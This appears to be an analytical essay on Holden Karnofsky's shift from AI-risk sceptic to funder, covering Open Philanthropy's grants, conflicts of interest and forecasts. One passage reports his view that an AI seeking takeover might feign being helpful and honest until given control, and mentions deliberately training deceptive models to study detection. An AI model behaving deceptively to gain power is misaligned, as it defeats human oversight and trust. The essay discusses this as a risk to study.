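In 2021 Karnofsky wrote a series of blog posts arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He thought AI that automated scientific research might bring enormous change in a short time. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The series drew on research by a team at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who later led that team, remembers "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" as a summary of the ideas it was testing.

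Karnofsky took leave from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI safety directly. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes his job there as working on preparations for highly advanced AI, including the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous.

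He explained his views at length that July in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked how well humanity was handling AI on a scale from 0 to 10, he answered, "Probably pretty close to a 0." He put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people stayed this reckless. In 2014 he had told Yudkowsky that AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well.

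He had also moved towards Yudkowsky's view on whether good behaviour in tests shows that an AI is safe. He said the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to act helpful, harmless and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Yudkowsky had given him much the same warning in 2013, using the example of the AI that produces smiles.

Even so, Karnofsky was more hopeful about the research than he had been in 2012. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, including deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to detect them. He said researchers could now tell whether they had solved such problems, which was the feedback he had found missing from the Singularity Institute's work.

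He defended working at an AI company mainly by arguing that the race is not a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He argued that many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He thought that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome in itself, but the world would be worse off overall. A leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and show what the newest models can do. He also said that the risk could not become really low without government policy.

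Critics have since attacked him for defending Anthropic when it dropped what they regard as core safety commitments. They have a point, because his case for Anthropic being at the front of AI development depends on it behaving better than the rivals that would replace it.

### Did the money help to build the danger?

The OpenAI grant is the usual evidence for this charge, but critics can make a broader one, that the movement to make AI safer supplied some of the talent, money and respectability for companies racing to build it. Dario Amodei, one of the advisers behind the 10% estimate, went from OpenAI to lead Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part as a private investor. Graduates of programmes Open Philanthropy funded now work at all the leading AI companies.

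Karnofsky replies that others would have raced anyway. This is fairly convincing for 2025, when there were many well-funded competitors, but less so for 2017, when Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations that clearly fitted its description. One strong competitor matters much more in a field of two than in a field of ten. He could still be right that safety-minded companies are better than the alternative, but today's race is poor evidence that helping an early competitor did no harm.

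This objection applies less to most of the safety grants. Training someone to test models for dangerous abilities may help a company sell its products, but it also gives governments and the public information they would otherwise lack.

### Did it favour some research over others?

When one funder supplies so much of a field's money, its opinions affect what researchers can work on. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists work that Open Philanthropy was funding only partly or not at all. The list includes most "agent foundations" research, the theoretical work MIRI was known for, which Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its standard. It also includes many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence.

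The preferences of Good Ventures, its main donor, also affect what Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving has admitted that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not be a good fit for Good Ventures. It also admitted to blind spots and invited other funders to correct them.

In its defence, Open Philanthropy says it has deliberately supported people who disagree with it and with one another. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* cites two studies of whether AI makes biological attacks easier, both by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also held an essay contest and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged the organisation's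 thinking about AI risk.

These examples show that it tolerates disagreement about how dangerous AI is. They are weaker evidence about whether it will fund an approach that its advisers think is hopeless. The better remedy is more funders, and some have appeared. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round on the advice of a panel that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, two of MIRI's leaders. Moskovitz, whose fortune was behind the 2016 decision, is one of Lightcone Commons' donors.

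### Did it take money from the world's poorest people?

Money spent on AI safety is not available for other causes, such as bednets. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the $351 million for 2025 could have saved about 70,000 people. In 2024 the organisation committed $168 million to AI work, while Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* records $87 million for GiveWell's recommended charities. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his 2025 letter that it still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds.

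The usual reply is that total giving has grown. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and it later raised this to $1 billion, about what it expects to spend on AI safety that year. Its largest grant in any field is $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it funded together with GiveWell. GiveWell's research staff grew from 38 to 79 in two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

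When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, they now give the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, where they may help pay for nets. They do this so that nobody can say their AI policy grants serve a financial interest. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares could turn out to be worth much less.

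This shows that AI has not crowded out global health altogether, but the two still compete for money. Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge, made because it expects other donors to give far more in future. More than four million young children still die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and GiveWell says it has more good opportunities than money. Nobody has measured how much the AI grants reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so it is not known whether they were worth their cost.

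### The forecast and the bet, ten years on

Half of the 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast have now passed. AI does not yet meet his definition of transformative, since it has not taken over most of the jobs people did in 2016 or caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But Coefficient Giving thinks it may meet that definition within the next few years. When Berger and Oehlsen looked back in 2025, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033. They wrote that a 10% chance by 2036 had felt very bold in 2016, and that some of their early views now looked accurate or even conservative.

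If transformative AI arrives by 2036, that will not prove that 10% was the right number, and someone who said 50% in 2016 will deserve more credit. Berger made a similar concession about his own forecasts in 2026, when he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow down.

Karnofsky's reasons for the number are a better test of his thinking than the number itself. He had expected progress to come from deep learning and a few further general breakthroughs. The transformer appeared in 2017, and models based on it now write software, solve mathematical problems and translate languages. His advisers had understood the technology well. He was also right that the cause was neglected, since other large donors took years to fund it.

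His case that early technical work would be useful has held up less well. Open Philanthropy spent little on technical safety research until 2025, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff and was disappointed with the results of its earlier grants. Berger now thinks Open Philanthropy was too slow to notice that more capable models had made the research more productive. Funding training programs such as MATS worked better, and so did funding tests. AI companies and government institutes now check new models before release with two sets of tests that Open Philanthropy funded, one for hacking and one for biology.

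Karnofsky's fear of a political backlash was also reasonable. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organised lobby formed against such laws. Berger had not predicted how strong the opposition would be, and he has wondered whether safety advocates provoked some of it by going too far.

Nobody can say yet whether the 2016 decision has made an AI catastrophe less likely. Even if one happens, the grants may have been a sensible bet, because Karnofsky said from the start that such work would probably fail. The clearest fault in his 2016 reasoning, whatever the outcome, is that he didn't ask whether his own programme might speed up dangerous AI. He should have done so before it paid $30 million to OpenAI.

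## Was the change of mind principled?

It makes sense to judge whether Karnofsky's change of mind was principled by asking whether he kept to his existing standards, whether the evidence that moved him could have pointed the other way, and whether improper motives played a part. The way AI has developed since 2016 cannot settle the question, because he could have reached the right conclusion out of loyalty to his friends or the wrong one through careful reasoning.

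### What became of the 2012 objections?

The table lists Karnofsky's main objections from 2012. "Dropped" means that he stopped relying on an objection although nobody had shown it was wrong.

| Objection in 2012 | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launching an AGI that everyone believed was Friendly would probably end in catastrophe | Dropped | Nobody disproved it, but the work he supported from 2016 did not involve such a launch |
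| The institute had neglected tool AI | Overtaken by events | He gave the idea less weight by 2016, and companies later built agents |
| Friendliness theory would matter little to how people built AI | Still held | Open Philanthropy's 2016 review took a similar view of most of MIRI's research |
| The difference between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look unimportant | Refuted | He accepted by early 2015 that value alignment was a real risk, and AI companies now work on it |
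| The institute argued its case vaguely | Conceded by the institute | Bostrom later made a similar case more clearly |
| It lacked impressive endorsements | Overtaken by events | Stuart Russell and others took up the concern, though not the institute's plans |
| It avoided tests of its own ability | Partly still held | Most reviewers were unimpressed in 2016, but he had come to expect less feedback from speculative work |
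| Its staff thought they were unusually rational, without good evidence | Partly conceded, then dropped | Muehlhauser admitted some overconfidence, and the complaint played little part in later decisions |
| Its daily work had little to do with its goal | Overtaken by events | It concentrated on research from 2013 |
| It had lost a large sum to theft | Conceded by the institute | It tightened its controls |
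| A tiny chance of success was not reason enough to give | Still held | The institute's leaders agreed |
| Withholding money would serve its mission better than donating | Dropped | Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 |

Only one of the twelve was clearly refuted. Most of the others concerned the institute as an organisation, and Karnofsky could have kept nearly all of those and still supported work on AI. To support the cause, he had to accept that a machine's goals could be a serious problem, that people could usefully work on it early, and that the experts' silence did not mean they had an answer.

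### How far did he have to move?

In 2012 Karnofsky already called reducing the risk of global catastrophes "a relatively high-potential cause", and he had put it on the agenda for GiveWell Labs. But he didn't think caring about a cause was a good reason to support the only organisation working on it.

Karnofsky's two accounts from 2016 give different impressions of how far his views had moved. In Open Philanthropy's May post explaining its decision, he wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation was whether anyone could do useful work on it. On this account, he had been waiting for something worth funding. That September, in the short summary of how his thinking had changed, he wrote that the most important question had been why so few experts were concerned, and that he had gone from sceptic to advocate.

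The two accounts are compatible, since experts might have been unconcerned because they saw nothing useful to do. The 2011 record gives some support to the May version. On the phone with Tallinn, Karnofsky said it was as though "there is a bomb, but none of us knows anything about bombs". In his analogy, a bomb squad might or might not be coming, and he thought people who knew so little should put their energy elsewhere. He was willing to assume a danger for the sake of argument, and mainly doubted that the institute could do anything about it.

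### Did he keep to the conditions he had set?

The 2012 post ends with a section on how Karnofsky's views might change. He promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of replies if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board had endorsed them. He could not promise to read every comment, and he warned that official replies might lower his opinion as well as raise it, which gave the institute a reason to choose them well. He said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind, and that clear statements from Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil endorsing the institute's arguments would shift his views "somewhat".

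Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both replied that summer, and Karnofsky answered them in the comments. But *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his long 2016 document, does not include either reply among the causes of his change of mind. Although he had asked for written arguments, he was moved mostly by other people's behaviour.

Karnofsky's conditions applied to the institute and not to AI risk as a cause, so his change of mind did not really breach them. He followed them fairly closely with the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. It got a small grant in 2016, when most reviewers were unimpressed, and a much larger one in 2017, after an outstanding researcher praised its work.

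Karnofsky had set a more relevant condition in May 2011. He told Tallinn that he saw value in discussions of this kind but thought the institute was concentrating on an unhelpful part of the subject. He said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

No such consensus had formed by 2016, and Karnofsky had concluded that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on the subject. So he replaced his old standard for trusting a strange idea rather than meeting it.

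Karnofsky had a good reason to stop waiting for expert approval. Deferring to experts only makes sense if some of them have examined the question, and he no longer believed that a relevant profession existed. But his new standard was easier to meet, since many bad ideas have no expert rebuttal because no expert has bothered to write one. His rule for guarding against these was not to bet on any idea he had not investigated thoroughly. That rule helps only if the investigation is good, and outsiders could see little of this one.

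### Had his view of timing really changed?

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that during 2015 he had "significantly changed" his mind about how soon to expect transformative AI. This is puzzling given his earlier emails with Tallinn. In June 2011 Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more. Karnofsky replied the same day that this was not a key point of disagreement and that the estimate "doesn't sound unreasonable" to him.

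Tallinn's estimate was at least as bold as the one Karnofsky published five years later. It ran to 2031, and in the same email Tallinn described a full AGI as a machine that outdid the best human teams at every intellectual task. Karnofsky's 10% estimate ran to 2036 and covered any AI that changed the world enough. A machine that fulfilled Tallinn's forecast would almost certainly have fulfilled Karnofsky's too.

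This is partly because finding a number reasonable is different from believing it. In the same 2011 reply, Karnofsky wrote that trying to quantify a probability he had very little sense of could make his message less clear. By May 2016 he had spent about a year on the question, and he thought his estimate would not fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of work.

He had also changed his mind about what would come before AGI. He explained that when he described AGI as "far" off in 2011, he meant far in technology more than in years. He expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come first, even if AGI arrived within 20 years. One might be a "philosopher AI" that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and quickly made the institute's work obsolete, so he did not see a short timeline as a reason to start early. By 2016 he thought that deep learning and perhaps one to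 three similar breakthroughs might be enough for AGI, which left much less room for helpful narrow AIs to arrive first.

This makes Karnofsky's two statements consistent, but he did not say it himself. In the May 2016 post on the decision, he wrote that he "now" saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and gave this as a reason to think early work could be useful. Readers would not have guessed that he had been unmoved by a similar figure in 2011.

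### Could the evidence have gone the other way?

Much of the evidence that changed Karnofsky's mind could have gone the other way. AI researchers might have panned *Superintelligence*, as he expected, and any of the three senior researchers GiveWell interviewed in 2014 might have produced a strong rebuttal. He also described a more general prediction that failed. He had thought he ought to become more like people with obvious achievements, and if that was right, learning more about the topics that interested effective altruists should have brought him closer to conventional wisdom. Instead, he moved closer to the effective altruists' views.

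Karnofsky's decision to give tool AI less weight is harder to defend. He did so partly because no AI researchers seemed to use the idea in the debate over the book. That is evidence of what researchers thought, but it does not refute the idea, because a safety measure can be good even if nobody in the field has considered it.

Karnofsky's reaction makes more sense because tool AI had also been his best guess at why experts ignored the institute. The researchers' silence counted strongly against that guess, but only weakly against tool AI as a way to build safe machines. Deep learning and reinforcement learning gave him a better reason to doubt that approach. Yudkowsky and Tallinn had already warned him of technical problems with it, so on this point the new evidence only led him to accept what his critics had told him.

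Discovering that experts had no hidden counterargument removed a reason for reassurance, but it was not itself evidence of danger. Suppose the arguments alone would have led Karnofsky to put the chance of a serious danger at 30%, and he had cut this to 5% out of respect for the experts. Learning that they had never looked into it would justify returning to 30%, but no higher. Any further increase would have to come from the arguments themselves or from new evidence about AI.

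Karnofsky also shifted the burden of proof. In the 2011 call, Tallinn said it fell on anyone who claimed that the institute's work could not be useful, and Karnofsky later wrote that they had "a big disagreement" about this. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that a probability below 10% for transformative AI within 20 years "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time". This is uncomfortably close to an argument he rejected in the same post, that a probability must be reasonably high because nobody can prove it is low. He had a partial defence, because he named findings that would have led him to a lower figure. But he also admitted that nobody had a solid basis for any estimate, so the lack of a good case for 5% does little to support 10%.

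Outsiders could not judge how close those findings had come to supporting the opposite conclusion. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he wanted philanthropists to discuss their reasoning and mistakes in public so that others could learn from them. His account of his own change of mind is unusually full by that standard, but the conversations behind his view of timing were mostly undocumented or confidential.

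### Did he relax his demand for feedback because it was in the way?

In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the institute for having no good way to find out whether it was succeeding. By 2016, when he was about to fund work on machines that had not been built, he accepted that a project could do a lot of good with little feedback. He may have relaxed his standard because work on AI risk could not meet it.

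The dates partly count against this. GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs in September 2011, and one of the first things it did for the project was the survey of philanthropic successes that had weakened his faith in feedback. GiveWell did not start investigating AI risk until January 2014.

GiveWell's ordinary charity work also played a part. Karnofsky found that measuring what charities achieved was much harder than he had expected. By his old reasoning, this should have made him think less of charities, since they would be even less able to tell when they were failing. But on site visits he saw fewer problems than he had expected, including at charities he had not come to assess. He also came to value smaller signs of progress, such as a group hiring people with strong reputations or attracting the attention of important figures.

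He made exceptions outside AI too. Open Philanthropy worked on immigration policy and land use reform, where he thought simple arguments led to unusual conclusions, and it was willing to wait years for results in policy work. He still thought most effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback, and he recommended GiveWell's top charities to people with little time to investigate, as he had before.

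This defence has two weaknesses. Karnofsky did much of his reading about history in the couple of years before he wrote the document, when he was already warming to AI risk. He also explained his greater openness to simple, strange arguments by giving the case for AI risk as an example of one that had proved worth taking seriously, so that example cannot count as independent support for working on AI. Even without it, the foundations and the site visits are decent evidence that he had other reasons to change his standard.

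### Friends, housemates and family

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind only because he had made new friends. He called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He had come across some people's views through his housemate Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and then joined Open Philanthropy. He described his other housemates as sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it. Outside work he had little to do with anyone else in the community, though many of his colleagues belonged to it.

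This leaves out Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, the friends who advised Karnofsky on timing. Their influence was both professional and personal, so he could not easily have separated the two.

But some of these friendships go back to his sceptical period. Karnofsky thanked both Amodei and Beckstead for commenting on a draft of the 2012 critique, although he noted that reviewers did not necessarily agree with it. Amodei had also doubted the institute's whole picture of the problem on the call with Tallinn a year earlier, but by 2016 his views helped support the 10% estimate. Karnofsky did not replace sceptical friends with believers, since at least one of his friends became more concerned about AI over the same period, either because they saw the same evidence or because they influenced each other.

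Status could also have affected Karnofsky. Someone who wanted to avoid an embarrassing cause would have kept away from AI risk in 2012 and approved of it once famous people took it up, much as he did. The best evidence against this is his June 2014 note, written before *Superintelligence* came out, in which he already guessed that AI deserved to be a priority.

#### The OpenAI disclosures

The clearest conflict of interest concerns a later decision, the OpenAI grant that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. It did not say when any of these relationships began, so it is unclear from the disclosure whether they affected Karnofsky's change of mind before 2016.

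Ties to OpenAI matter a great deal for the grant, because Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI as a possible partner, and at least two of those advisers worked there. The advisers may have been right about OpenAI's importance, as events suggest, but Open Philanthropy gave no sign that they or Karnofsky had recused themselves from the decision.

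In an online discussion, one critic declined to judge whether the grant was unprincipled but argued that funders should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that nobody has to work out how suspicious each case is. Another worried that readers might never learn of a similar conflict today, because Open Philanthropy had changed its policy on publishing such relationships. Internally, Open Philanthropy does ask the staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends and former employers whose interests might overlap with their work. Its lawyers then decide which conflicts require the investigator to take further steps, but outsiders have to trust that this process works.

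#### Anthropic

Karnofsky's financial ties to AI companies later grew much larger. He wrote in online comments that his wife was president and co-founder of Anthropic and owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Her pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity was not legally binding, and she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. She did not plan to sell or give away the whole Anthropic stake, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. He said selling them would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to the company's president.

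Karnofsky declined to reveal the size of the stake, saying that readers did not need it to put his statements in context. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that tens of billions of dollars would bring far more power than one billion, even if the owner meant to give it all away. The reader had a point, since knowing the amount would help people judge how much influence the family could have over AI and philanthropy, as well as how much Karnofsky might gain.

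None of this can explain Karnofsky's change of mind, because Anthropic did not exist until 2021, but it is a good reason to be careful with his later defence of the company. He was no longer running Open Philanthropy when he went to work at Anthropic, having left the funder in April 2024.

### What he thought of his own mistakes

In the section "To what extent was I mistaken?" of the 2016 document, Karnofsky set himself a stricter test than whether his old views were wrong. He asked whether he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, and whether he had held on to his views for bad reasons, such as stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status people, a failure to understand the other side, or a simple contradiction he should have noticed.

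He knew of no good way to find out whether any of this was true, but it did not feel true to him. He had talked at length with people who disagreed, understood their basic logic and considered whether his motives were at fault. New observations had gradually changed his mind. Even so, he did not think he had held the best possible views given what he knew, and he said many people had educated themselves better with similar effort.

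Elsewhere in the document he was less sure of his motives. People from the community had accused him of rejecting their ideas only because they sounded absurd, and he conceded that this might have been a factor, "even a major one". But he said his conscious worry was that people with strange conclusions, thin arguments and few achievements had probably missed something.

His test is also one-sided, because he uses it to look for bad reasons for having stayed a sceptic. Someone who suspects him of following his friends would want him to look just as hard for bad reasons for changing his mind. He did discuss his social circle, and he warned that his new views might be at least as flawed as his old ones. He also wrote that he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable for still holding his earlier views.

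### Which verdict fits best?

The strongest argument that Karnofsky was unprincipled is that several of his standards moved in the same direction within about four years. He stopped needing experts to endorse an idea, asked for less feedback, and began to expect sceptics to justify a low probability. This pattern is reasonable grounds for suspicion because each change made it easier to agree with people he liked and worked with, and outsiders could not see much of the evidence.

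However, these standards depended on the same belief. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that someone competent had probably already examined any really important problem, so it made sense for him to wait for endorsements and to distrust amateurs with an untested theory. Once he had good reason to doubt that belief, he also had reason to reconsider the standards.

Karnofsky's treatment of MIRI is also evidence that his change of mind was principled. He had changed his mind about the danger, but he did not pretend that he had been wrong about everything else. Open Philanthropy published an unflattering review of MIRI's research and gave it much less than the full amount it had considered. Someone who had changed sides out of loyalty would probably have embraced the organisation he once attacked.

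Karnofsky's change of mind is best described as principled but late. Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of Open Philanthropy's early views on AI, thinks those views were still far too relaxed in 2016. Karnofsky was late even by his own test of whether he could easily have changed his mind sooner. The obvious way to check his guess about the experts was to ask them, but GiveWell did not interview senior AI researchers about their silence until 2014.

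GiveWell was small and had other work to do, so some delay was reasonable. Still, Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky in July 2012 that the leading AI textbook, which Russell co-wrote, discussed the problem. One conversation with Russell that summer might have saved Karnofsky a year or more.
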